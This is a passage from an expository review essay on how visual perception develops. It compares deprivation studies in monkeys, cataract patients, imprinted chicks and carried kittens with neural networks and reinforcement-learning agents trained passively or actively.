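The network makes Sugita's results easier to explain without an inborn face template, because a monkey that has seen many objects might use the same features to tell faces apart. It does less to explain the missing face patches. AlexNet's channels have no positions relative to one another, so they cannot form a patch, and a brain scanner would probably miss a preference as weak and rare as the deprived network's. The network also did better than Sharma and Livingstone's monkeys, whose neurons showed no significant tuning to identity. Its classifiers could use tens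 of thousands of outputs and hundreds of labelled pictures of each person, far more than a recording from a monkey provides, but the same kind of recording did reveal identity in normal monkeys.

Networks like AlexNet may also differ from monkey brains in a more basic way. In a study described in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), cells in macaque face patches first responded to any object, then rapidly switched to responding only to faces. A unit in such a network has fixed tuning, so it can't reproduce the switch.

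### People treated for dense cataracts

Babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes see no clear shapes, including faces, until surgeons remove the clouded lenses. In *Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness*, Gandhi, Singh and colleagues followed congenitally blind children for several months after surgery to give them sight. The children showed no sign of an inborn template for faces, but they learned to tell faces from other things very well through ordinary seeing. An inborn template could have faded during their years of blindness, and a similar loss could have occurred in the monkeys.

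Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation* (2025), scanned adults who had gone without patterned vision for a much shorter time. The 14 people in the analysis had lacked it for 3 to 143 days after birth, and had then had at least 18 years to catch up. In the scanner they saw six pictures each of faces, bodies, houses, tools and words.

Mattioni and colleagues tried to decode from the scans which picture a person was viewing and which category it belonged to. Telling apart six pictures of the same kind, such as six houses, depends mainly on fine visual detail and works best in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Decoding there was less accurate in the cataract group than in people with normal histories. Telling faces from houses or tools depends more on later areas on the underside of the brain, where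 the researchers found no difference between the groups.

The cataract group still had blurrier vision than the controls, and most of them had involuntary eye movements. To test the effect of poor vision alone, Mattioni and colleagues showed blurred pictures to other people who had always seen normally. Blur made decoding worse in the early and later areas. In the later areas, decoding was better for the cataract group than for these viewers, presumably because the cataract group had had decades to learn to sort blurred images into categories.

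A simulation with AlexNet gave a similar pattern. A network trained and tested on degraded images did badly in its early layers but caught up with a normal network in its later ones. A network trained on clear images and tested on degraded ones never caught up. This supports the idea that later stages adapt to poor input, but the simulation did not model a few months of blindness followed by better sight, so it provides little evidence about early deprivation itself.

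The evidence of permanent damage to early visual cortex is also weaker than it looks. The cataract group's early areas did no worse than those of normal people looking at blurred pictures, so poor vision during testing could account for much of the deficit. Mattioni and colleagues argue against this because members with sharper vision did not have significantly better results, but such a relationship could easily go undetected in a group of 14.

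Other studies found more damage in the later areas. In *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025) report that people treated for congenital cataracts had markedly reduced selectivity for faces but normal selectivity for scenes. Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys showed the same combination, but they had seen scenes all their lives. Because the cataract patients had not, scene regions seem to need early vision less than face regions do. Lasting blur might contribute to the difference, since it hides facial features more than the layout of a room.

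The length of the deprivation probably explains some of the disagreement. Three of Mattioni and colleagues' participants had missed ten days of sight or fewer. The researchers note that earlier studies examined people and monkeys who had been deprived for much longer and had had less time to recover. They cite a preliminary report on monkeys that spent a year in darkness. The monkeys' early visual cortex seemed unimpaired, but their later visual areas responded to pictures without distinguishing between categories. Mattioni and colleagues found the reverse pattern in their own participants.

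Recovery can take a long time. *Increase in Neural Conduction Speed Following Treatment for Extended Visual Deprivation* found that the brain's responses to visual input sped up to typical adult values within a year of treatment, but at nearly a tenth of the rate seen in infants. Maurer, in *Critical Periods Reexamined*, concludes from studies of children treated for cataracts that vision has several sensitive periods, and that the age at which an ability normally develops does not predict when deprivation can damage it. Basic abilities suffer more when only one eye was deprived, as expected from the competition between a kitten's eyes, but higher-level perception suffers more when both were. Maurer suggests that other senses may take over some of the unused cortex during the deprivation.

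Sorting pictures into faces and houses is also a fairly easy test. Mattioni and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found people with similarly short deprivation had trouble with finer judgements about faces, and that their own scans could have missed the cause. Sharma and Livingstone's monkeys had their clearest deficits in this kind of judgement. Showing the cataract group the same few people with different expressions, as Sharma and Livingstone did with monkeys, would test whether their brains represent individual faces normally.

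## Chicks raised with a single object and networks given the same views

The face-deprived monkeys still saw toys, fur and gloved hands every day because infant monkeys need a caregiver. Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so an experimenter can hatch one in the dark, raise it alone in a box and control everything it sees. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, point out that young monkeys, rats and pigeons all need a caregiver. Watching the caregiver could teach them which changes in an image come from a single object turning or moving away.

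### A week with one object

The box is 66 centimetres long, with white plastic walls and a screen at each end. The only objects in it are the ones on the screens, and the chicks are fed grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. Staff look after the chicks in darkness, wearing night-vision goggles. A camera in the ceiling records each chick's position nine times a second, day and night.

The test relies on imprinting, so the chick needs no training or reward. A chick becomes attached to an object it sees soon after hatching and tries to stay near it. After the critical period for imprinting ends, experimenters can show that object on one screen and a different object on another more than a hundred times, with little effect on what the chick has learned. If the chick reliably spends more time near the object it imprinted on, it can tell the two apart.

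Wood (2013), in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, raised 35 chicks this way. For its first week, each chick saw a single virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed that object turning through the same range and through 11 new ones. The other screen showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, from the familiar angle. The chicks recognised their own object from all 11 new ranges, even though on most trials the unfamiliar object was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before. Simply comparing pictures would have led them to the wrong screen on those trials.

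Wood concluded that the newborn brain has a built-in ability to recognise objects from any angle. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a week of looking at one object is too little experience to learn this ability.

### Giving networks the chicks' views

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption with what they call a digital twin. They copied the chamber in a video game engine and sent a virtual agent with a camera on its head to random places inside it. The agent kept its gaze on the object while moving, then stopped and turned its head 30 degrees each way about three axes. The researchers recorded 10,000 images from each of the four rearing conditions.

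They then trained networks on these images without labels, using five methods. One method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it or changing its colours. It then trains the network to produce similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for different images. Other methods train the network to compress each image and then reconstruct it.

After training, the researchers froze the networks so that they could not learn during the test. They then showed the networks images of both objects from all 12 viewpoint ranges. Using the networks' outputs, they trained a simple classifier to tell the objects apart in 11 of the ranges and tested it on the twelfth. Accuracy ranged from 68.5 to 82.6 per cent across the five methods, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

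Much of that success didn't come from the chicks' views. These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image and so have some knowledge of how images work built into their design. With random weights and no training at all, a network with 10 layers scored 60.1 per cent and one with 34 layers scored 76.1. Pandey and colleagues compared several sizes and methods, including these:

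| Network and training method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| 4 layers, successive views | 52.5% | 77.2% |

The last row is the best evidence that the chamber contains enough to learn from, because that network was close to guessing when it started. It learned from time instead of altered copies. Objects seldom change identity from one moment to the next, so a learner that treats successive views as the same thing will usually be right. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, give the exact objective. Let *s* be the similarity between the network's outputs for two images, which is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they are unrelated. For each image, add up *e*²ˢ over the next two images to get *A*, and over all the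 others in the batch to get *B*. Training then reduces

loss = −ln( *A* / (*A* + *B*) )

Suppose there are eight other images. A network that gives the same output for everything has a loss of −ln(2/10), or 1.61. If it gives matching outputs for the next two views and unrelated outputs for the other eight, the loss falls to 0.43. Reducing the loss therefore links each view of the turning object to the next, without any labels identifying them as the same object.

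The 2023 study used this objective to train vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn from scratch how the patches relate to one another. After training on 80,000 images, transformers of every size did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest scored lower than the rest. By comparison, if a brain takes in about ten images a second, a chick that sleeps half the time gets around 3 million in its first week. However, the networks went through their images 100 times.

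### How fair the comparison is

The classifier had a great advantage over the chicks because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 angles. The classifiers that detected faces using a network trained without faces had a similar advantage. When Pandey and colleagues trained the classifier on only one viewpoint range, its performance dropped but stayed well above chance.

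They also devised a test with no labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the one familiar object from the frozen network's outputs, then compared its errors on the two objects. A larger error for the unfamiliar object counted as recognising the familiar one. The convolutional network passed, as did three of four transformers. But the test used thousands of images, so even a small difference would be statistically significant. For the convolutional network, the difference works out at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, comparing them for a single pair of images, one of each object, would have identified the familiar object only about 57 per cent of the time.

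Another comparison suggests that the main test measures general visual skills more than knowledge of a particular object. The researchers trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras worn by adults in everyday life. This video presumably showed neither test object, yet seven of the 11 networks did better than their counterparts trained on views from the chamber, two did worse and two did about the same. Most of the differences were modest, so for this task, views of a bare room with one object were nearly as good for training as video of everyday life.

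Most of the networks that learned from time did worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks, and their results matched the average chick's about as closely as individual chicks' results did. This could mean that the networks and chicks learned in a similar way, or only that some views are hard for any learner. Wood and Wood (2015) found that chicks did worse when less of the object was visible, and networks presumably would too.

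Because of these results, Pandey and colleagues withdrew Wood's original conclusion. They now argue that chicks are born with a general ability to learn from how images change over time, and need no inborn knowledge of how objects look from different angles. The networks show that such knowledge isn't necessary in principle, but chicks may still have it, and there is evidence that they are not entirely general learners. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, exposed newly hatched chicks to an artificial companion of one colour and then tested how they responded to other colours. How the chicks generalised did not fit a model of a learner without biases.

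### Machines that had to find the object themselves

The networks learned passively from images that a scripted agent had collected, and a classifier made the choices, whereas a chick has to walk to the correct screen. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 312 reinforcement-learning agents in a virtual chamber and let them control their own movements. Each agent took a million steps in the chamber before the researchers froze its network and tested it as Wood had tested the chicks.

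| Result | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their object to a blank screen | 100% | 37% |
| Recognised it across new views | 87% | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent of agents that succeeded may have done so by chance. An agent counted as successful if it showed a statistically significant preference for the right object, and agents moving at random could pass such a test up to 5 per cent of the time. Another 21 per cent significantly preferred the wrong object, the one that looked more like the picture they had grown up with.

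An agent that wandered away from the object could still have learned features good enough to tell the objects apart. Chicks are drawn to what is familiar, but these agents were rewarded for novelty. One version, for instance, received more reward when it failed to predict what it would see next. Such an objective does not encourage an agent to stay beside an object it knows well, so it is surprising that any of them imprinted.

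Pak and colleagues likewise suspect that the problem lies in memory, decision-making and action, because earlier networks had learned suitable features from the same surroundings. This is plausible but unproven, since their agents' visual systems had only two convolutional layers, while the smallest convolutional network in the 2024 study had four. Running the 2024 classifier on the frozen agents would show whether their visual systems had captured the information. A strong score would suggest that the problem was in how the agents used what they saw.

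The gap also appears when backgrounds change. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, researchers raised chicks with one object on one background and tested whether they recognised it on new backgrounds. All of the real chicks recognised it, but none of the artificial chicks did, apparently because they had learned the object and its background as a single picture.

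### Objects that jump and objects without surfaces

Chicks can learn from a single object, but how well they learn depends on how it is shown. In Wood and Wood's 2015 experiment, ten chicks spent their first week with an object that appeared in only three positions, 15 degrees apart, and jumped from one to the next each second. All ten became attached to it, but they chose it over an unfamiliar object in only 59 per cent of trials, and only six did significantly better than chance. Chicks in the 2013 study did better with a smoothly turning object.

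Besides jumping, the jumping object turned through half the angle of the smooth one and showed the chicks three distinct images instead of 72. A later study, *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, tested smoothness more directly and again found that recognition was worse when objects did not move smoothly. This is to be expected if chicks learn by linking successive views, because a jump breaks the link.

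An object's speed seems to matter too. Chicks raised with fast-moving objects form representations that are distorted in the direction of the motion and don't carry over to new viewpoints. An earlier study had also reported that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects, but Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, could not reproduce this. With objects similar to the original ones, Lemaire's chicks strongly preferred the fast one. The finding about distorted representations may still be right, because which objects chicks prefer to look at is a separate question from which ones they can learn to recognise.

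The second harmful restriction is more surprising, because adults of many species, including pigeons, can recognise objects in line drawings. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, raised chicks with moving outlines that had no colour, texture or shading inside them, and tested them with outlines too. They compared these chicks with others raised and tested with ordinary surfaces. The table shows how many in each group individually did better than chance:

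| What the chicks saw | With surfaces | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| A solid object turning through 60 degrees | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| A solid object turning through 360 degrees | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A series of flat red shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

In the first two experiments, the chicks were less attached to the outlines, and a chick that is less attached to its object does worse on a preference test. The third experiment used the same red for both groups. The two groups then became equally attached to their objects, and the gap between them was smaller but still present.

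The paper's statement that chicks raised with outlines failed to develop object recognition is somewhat too strong. In the first experiment, the six chicks raised with an outline of one particular object did better than chance as a group, though not nearly as well as those raised with its surfaces. Wood and Wood also acknowledge that a chick may see the difference between two outlines yet treat them as the same kind of thing. Nobody later raised the outline chicks among ordinary objects, so it is unknown whether the deficit lasts.

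An outline that turns smoothly still contains a good deal of information about an object's shape, but whether a learner can use it seems to depend on what the learner starts with. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, Pandey, Wood and Wood repeated the experiment with digital twins. Transformers that learned from successive views failed with outlines, as the chicks had, but convolutional networks with the same objective succeeded. The images therefore contained the information, and the convolutional networks' built-in assumptions evidently helped them extract it. Wood and Wood suggest that chicks may need to see real surfaces to develop cells that detect edges.

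### Objects that come back in the wrong place

All these restrictions reduced what the chicks could do. In another experiment, chicks received thousands of examples that contradicted ordinary experience, and the examples made no detectable difference.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested chicks for object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. They first raised eight chicks for four days with an object that moved around a virtual room with nothing to hide behind, so before the tests the chicks had never seen anything disappear behind something else. In the tests, when a chick approached the object, two screens rose from the virtual floor and the object went behind one of them for two minutes. In a harder version, one of the screens slid in front of the object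 and carried it back to the side. Each chick completed more than 700 trials. In the first minute, all eight spent more time by the screen hiding the object in the simple version, and seven did so in the harder one.

The second experiment also used eight chicks. Four grew up watching an object go behind one of two screens and come out from behind the same one. For the other four, it always came out from behind the opposite screen, with no visible path between them. Both patterns were reliable, so a chick that only learned what usually happens could have learned either. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the tests did not reveal where the object was. All eight chicks went to the screen that the object had gone behind, including the four that had never seen it reappear there.

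The hundreds of trials per chick leave little doubt about what each animal did, but with only four chicks in a group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two upbringings.

It is less clear what the chicks expected. A chick that went to wherever it last saw its object would behave the same way, even with no notion that the object was still there. The harder version in the first experiment counts against this rule, because the object disappeared in the middle and the chick had to follow the screen, but the second experiment did not include that version. The chicks might also have thought there were two identical objects, one going behind the left screen as another came out from behind the right. If so, they saw nothing impossible, and they would be correct to expect an object behind the screen they chose. Giving the object a conspicuous mark during rearing would make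 this interpretation less plausible but would not rule it out.

Any expectations the chicks had did not come from the pattern they had watched for four days. According to the proof about the locked door, learners with different experience can end up with the same representations if their starting design favours one conclusion strongly enough. That seems to be the case here.

Some experiences can still disrupt the expectation, however. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump develop impaired object permanence. Seeing smooth motion may therefore be permissive, like the ferrets' day of natural sight.

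### Training data from inside the egg

A bias this strong could come from genes that specify the relevant circuits directly, but Wood and colleagues propose that chicks might instead learn it before they hatch. Long before an embryo can see, waves of activity spread across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, somewhat as an object does. Connections between neurons also tend to strengthen when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, which favours patterns that continue smoothly over time. If a critical period then closed, the learned bias could persist despite later evidence against it.

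In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea. They simulated retinal waves with settings based on recordings from chicks, and trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of the waves with the same objective of matching successive views. They then checked the transformers for three features of newborn visual systems.

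The first was sensitivity to edges. The researchers showed the networks lines at ten angles and checked whether lines at similar angles produced similar outputs. They did only after training, especially in the early layers. The second was sensitivity to shape. Given four shapes in four colours, untrained networks grouped them by colour and trained ones by shape, mainly in the later layers. Finally, the trained networks' later layers combined information from larger areas of the image than their early layers did, which was hardly true before training. None of this happened when the researchers shuffled the order of the images, so the networks needed the waves' smooth movement, not just their appearance.

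*Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves* (Pandey, Wood and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the result for edges. That result may also explain why cells in newborn monkeys preferred particular angles before the monkeys had seen a contour. The result for shape is harder to interpret because retinal waves have no colour. A network given only these waves is not trained to represent colour, and that alone might make shape more prominent.

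No one tested these networks for object permanence, and it's unclear whether retinal waves could teach it. A wave spreads and dies out without passing behind something and emerging on the other side, so it provides examples of continuous movement but none of an object that persists while hidden. Researchers could train a network on waves, then on the world in which objects reappear behind the wrong screen, and see which screen it selects. A more direct test would be to disrupt the waves in chick embryos and test the chicks for object permanence after hatching.

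The 2026 transformer study also claims that if learning from waves is enough to organise a visual system, there is no need to give genes a central role. But showing that a process could produce a structure does not show that it does. The anaesthetised zebrafish larvae developed near-normal vision without any brain activity, so the waves are not essential for basic visual behaviour in at least one species.

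It is also hard to treat waves and genes as alternatives, because a chick that learned from the waves would be learning from data it had, in effect, inherited. The waves begin inside the embryo, so they carry no information about the particular world outside its egg. Any regularities in them come from the circuits that generate them, and natural selection shaped those circuits in a world where objects move continuously.

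## Kittens that were carried and agents that learn from another agent's actions

The networks that learned from the chicks' views used images collected by a scripted agent, which did little harm when the task was to tell two objects apart. Learning to act on what one sees is a harder test of whether second-hand experience is enough. In Richard Held and Alan Hein's classic version of this test, two kittens received nearly the same views, but only one controlled what it saw.

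### The kitten carousel

In *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*, Held and Hein (1963) studied ten pairs of kittens. Each pair shared a pivoting bar inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of the bar. The other rode in a small gondola at the other end, and a linkage made it move and turn with the walker, so the stripes moved past both kittens in much the same way. The rider could move its head and legs, but moving its legs did not affect where it went.

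Eight pairs lived in darkness until the walking kitten was strong enough to pull the load, at 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs had already seen patterned surroundings while held in place. Every pair then spent three hours a day in the drum and the rest in the dark.

The experimenters tested each kitten in three ways. They lowered it towards a surface to see whether it stretched out its paws, moved an object towards its face to see whether it blinked, and put it on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. In the eight dark-reared pairs, the walkers passed all three tests after an average of about 30 hours in the drum, while the riders failed. Walkers always stepped down on the shallow side of the cliff, and riders showed no preference.

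The carried kittens were not blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they behaved normally.

Confinement might have made the carried kittens timid or clumsy, so in 1970 Hein and colleagues had each kitten both walk and ride, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. When tested with the eye it had used while walking, the kitten stretched out its paws and avoided the deep side of the cliff, but it failed both tests with the other eye. Timidity or weak legs would have affected the kitten whichever eye was open, so they can't explain the difference.

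Hein and colleagues also found that kittens that had already been carried needed more hours of walking than other kittens before they stretched out their paws. They may have learned while being carried that their own steps do not change what they see, much as networks first trained on blurred photographs apparently learned that photographs have no fine detail.

Restricted experience can impair one movement without impairing another. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes kittens that wore collars that hid their paws, except when the kittens extended them while standing. These kittens stretched out their paws normally as a surface approached, but could not guide a paw to a target.

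### Kittens with something to watch

Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that the riders had paid little attention to the passing stripes. They put some kittens in a stationary cart in front of toy cars racing round a track. Others rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads. Neither group could walk, but both learned to tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not learn to tell the two sides apart.

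Walk and colleagues concluded that attention matters and walking does not. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, object that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so learn how those movements changed their view. The toy cars probably encouraged both attention and head movements, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Hein later proposed that visual guidance develops in stages, first for eye movements, then for head movements, walking and finally reaching.

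Held and Hein's broad conclusion, that an animal must move itself about to develop visually guided behaviour, therefore doesn't hold for depth. The experiment in which kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding isn't enough to restore it, because a kitten might have paid less attention while riding. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that an animal may need to see what a particular movement does in order to guide that movement by sight. The kittens in collars had plenty to look at as they walked around, but still could not reach accurately.

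It is also unclear how much the carried kittens could see. Froese and Ortiz-Garin note that a carried kitten might see the drop as well as one that walked, but not yet know what to do with its legs. Brain scans can help answer this question because they don't require the learner to act. Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, scanned 32 babies aged two to nine months, most of whom could not yet crawl. From a text-message survey of 222 caregivers, they estimated that a baby of 4.9 months, the median age in the scans, had spent 522 waking hours in motion, almost always moved by someone else.

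In infants, three brain regions that respond to scenes in adults already responded more to scenes than to faces or objects, so scene selectivity can appear before crawling. It is unclear whether being carried produced this selectivity. If exposure built it up gradually, the researchers would expect it to increase with age, but they found no significant increase.

Some other responses do seem to require control over what one sees. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, reared mice in virtual reality, where the scene moved either in step with their running or at random. In normal mice, certain cells in the visual cortex respond when the scene suddenly stops matching the mouse's running. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that mice reared without the normal link between running and vision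 lacked these responses, but developed them after first experiencing that link.

But taking away a mouse's control also disrupts the relation between its movements and what it sees, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out about this kind of experiment. They tried to avoid this problem with 35 pairs of adults who judged the widths of objects from vibrations in a hand-held sensor. Both people's sensors were fixed to the same sliding bar, so when one person moved it, the other's hand moved too. They found no evidence that control itself improved perception. However, several participants said they used strategies that did not rely on spatial perception, and adults have had decades to learn how movements change sensations.

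### Two agents and one stream of data

Artificial agents allow a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can give the passive learner a complete record of the active learner's actions. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a method they call tandem learning.

Their agents learn action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Suppose the action brings a reward *r* and leads to state *s′*. The agent then adjusts *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

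*r* + *γ* × *Q̄*(*s′*, *a\**)

Here *a\** is the action the agent currently values most in *s′*, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, and *Q̄* is a slightly older copy of the agent's network. When playing, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one.

In the tandem experiment, the active agent plays a game and stores its last million steps. Both agents train on the same samples from this store in the same order. They have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights. The passive agent plays only during tests and doesn't learn from them. Unlike a kitten in the gondola, it receives the active agent's actions and rewards along with the views.

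The passive agent, which learned from the active agent's actions, generally failed to learn to play well across 57 Atari video games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average. They gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on. It did better at easy games such as Pong, where many actions have no lasting consequences and a wrong choice often does no harm.

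To remove the difference in starting weights, the researchers then trained one agent normally for part of the usual time and copied it. The original kept playing but stopped learning, while the copy trained on the original's games. The copy started out identical to the skilled player it was learning from, but passive training did not maintain its skill, and its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

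### How an untried action comes to look good

In a hypothetical choice between two levers, the left one always gives a reward of 10 and the right one always gives 2. Each agent uses a very simple network that estimates the left lever's value as *b* and the right lever's as *b* + *c*. Both agents start with *b* = 0, but by chance *c* starts at −1 in the active agent and +1 in the passive one.

The active agent prefers the left lever, pulls it, receives 10 and keeps pulling it. Training on these pulls raises *b* to 10 in both agents and never changes *c*. The active agent now values the right lever at 9, and the passive agent values it at 11. Both agents value the left lever correctly but greatly overestimate the right one, and this error changes only the passive agent's choice. In a test, the passive agent pulls the right lever and receives 2. More data from the active agent will not help,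 because all of it comes from pulls of the left lever.

If the passive agent could learn from its own pulls, it would soon correct its mistake. After trying both levers, it would settle on *b* = 10 and *c* = −8, which gives the right lever its true value of 2. An agent that acts tends to try whatever it overvalues, so its data contain corrections for its own mistakes, but not necessarily for another agent's.

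Acting is less effective at correcting an undervalued action. If the right lever gave a reward of 20, the active agent would still value it at 9 and would not pull it until it chose it at random.

A few random pulls would fix this example, but Atari games have far too many situations for an agent to try every action in each one, so its network has to extrapolate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a learner cannot predict the outcome of an action in a given state when the data do not include that action there. A learner with a suitable bias might guess correctly, as the chicks did about hidden objects, but it cannot use the data to confirm the guess. For the passive agent, an untried action is like the door that never opens, although an agent allowed to act could try it.

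### Three suspected causes

An agent that updates from its own estimates can spread an error from one estimate to another. If a corridor leads to the levers, the passive agent will value the corridor at about 11 instead of 10, no matter how often the corridor appears in its data. Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether this explained the failure by calculating the passive agent's updates from the active agent's estimates. Both networks then trained towards the same targets, which were good enough for the active agent to learn from. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its performance improved only a little.

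In another test, the copy of a trained agent learned directly from the total reward that had followed each action, without using its own estimates. Its predictions for the recorded games became accurate, but its play still collapsed. The researchers concluded that updating from one's own estimates makes the problem worse but does not cause it. Even an agent that doesn't overestimate values in general can play badly if it ranks a bad action above a good one when the choice matters.

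Poor coverage of actions mattered much more. The passive agent performed closer to the active agent's level when the active agent made more random choices. Making the game sometimes ignore the chosen action at random and repeat the last one had no substantial effect, presumably because it introduced no new actions. A larger store of past experience helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

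Variety also mattered more than quantity in the experiments with a copied agent. One copy trained on a fixed set of a million steps recorded while the original was still learning, so the set contained the choices of many slightly different versions of the original. This copy lost its skill more slowly than one trained on an endless stream of new games from the frozen original.

The third possible cause was over-generalisation, which in the lever example happens when learning about the left lever raises the value of the right one. Extra updates made the passive agent worse, so too little training was not the problem. The researchers then had it use the lower layers of the active agent's network and train only the rest. It played better the more layers it shared, and with four of the five shared it matched the active agent. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner with less freedom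 to extrapolate. This is indirect evidence of over-generalisation, since the shared layers may also have contained useful features that the active agent had learned by acting. Experiments with networks of different sizes don't settle the matter, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether wider or deeper networks have the larger gap between the two agents.

Ostrovski and colleagues blame the combination of poor coverage and over-generalisation. This fits the lever example, where fixing either problem would work. Data on the right lever would correct *c*. An agent that kept a separate entry for each lever would not raise its estimate of one after pulling the other, although it would still need data on both to be sure of choosing well.

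### How much experience of its own an agent needs

A passive agent needs to collect only part of its training data itself. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, the passive agent's performance improved substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data came from its own play, and matched the active agent's at 50 per cent.

An agent that learns how its world works might be expected to have even less need to act for itself, because the consequences of an action don't depend on who takes it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested such agents on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. Each agent learned a model of its surroundings and used the model's predictions to practise. One passive agent received the active agent's data in the order it was collected. Another could sample from all the data from the start,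 which sometimes made it learn faster at first.

Both kinds of passive agent tended to end up performing worse than the active one. In a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Places along its final route had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for places along the passive agents' routes. Chen and colleagues think the passive agents learned to exploit errors in their models, which led them into unfamiliar places where the models were even less accurate. Giving them a model equivalent to the active agent's did not fully solve the problem, so the way they learned to choose actions also contributed to it.

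More varied data, such as recordings of an agent exploring, reduced the gap, whereas expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance. An expert seldom gets into trouble, so its recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. Chen and colleagues also let a passive agent collect some experience of its own, using its model's prediction errors to decide when it needed more. The passive agent matched the active one after collecting only 6 per cent as much data as the original dataset contained. This is less than the agents in the Atari experiments needed, but the tasks and learning methods differed.

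Imagined experience can replace some real experience. Even an agent that acts for itself trains partly on data from when it made different choices. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured how this affected a simulated dog learning to walk. They returned the dog to situations it had been in before, let it choose an action by its current policy and compared the result with the value it had predicted. Its predictions were less accurate for these actions than for actions it had taken in the past, even those held out of training. The dog also overestimated values more when it trained more times on each new piece of experience.

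Voelcker and colleagues made training much more stable by replacing 5 per cent of each batch of data with a learned model's predictions of what the agent's current choices would lead to. The model had learned from the same real experience, so its predictions added no new evidence about the world. They probably helped because an agent that always picks the highest-valued action tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates, while the model's errors do not depend on how the agent picks actions. But Chen and colleagues' agents, which learned to act entirely from a model's predictions, found and exploited the model's errors, so it may be important to keep the share of predicted data small.

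Robots often learn from recordings of people operating them by remote control. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, compare such a robot to the kitten in the gondola, with the advantage that the robot's recordings can include the motor commands. They argue that learning will still be inefficient if the robot cannot try actions and see what happens. The tandem experiment supports their argument, since its passive agent also had the commands. A robot that only imitates its operator does not have to estimate the value of untried actions, but the recordings may not include how to recover from a mistake the operator never made.

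If Chen and colleagues' 6 per cent figure applied to robots, a robot learning from 1,000 hours of recordings would need about 60 hours of its own practice. The 6 per cent figure comes from simulations, where a fall does no damage and the agent can start again immediately.

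## Deaf children without a shared language

Unlike the kittens in the gondola, a deaf child in a hearing family can usually move about freely and watch other people all day, but may have no language. Only 5 to 10 per cent of deaf children have deaf parents who sign, and few hearing parents become fluent signers (Gagne and Coppola, 2017, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*).

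Children who cannot hear speech well enough to learn it, and who never meet signers, still communicate by pointing, miming and gradually building a personal system of gestures called homesign. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, cite earlier findings that such children put their gestures in regular orders that their mothers' gestures lack. But hearing relatives only partly understand the system, and they use it only with the deaf person.

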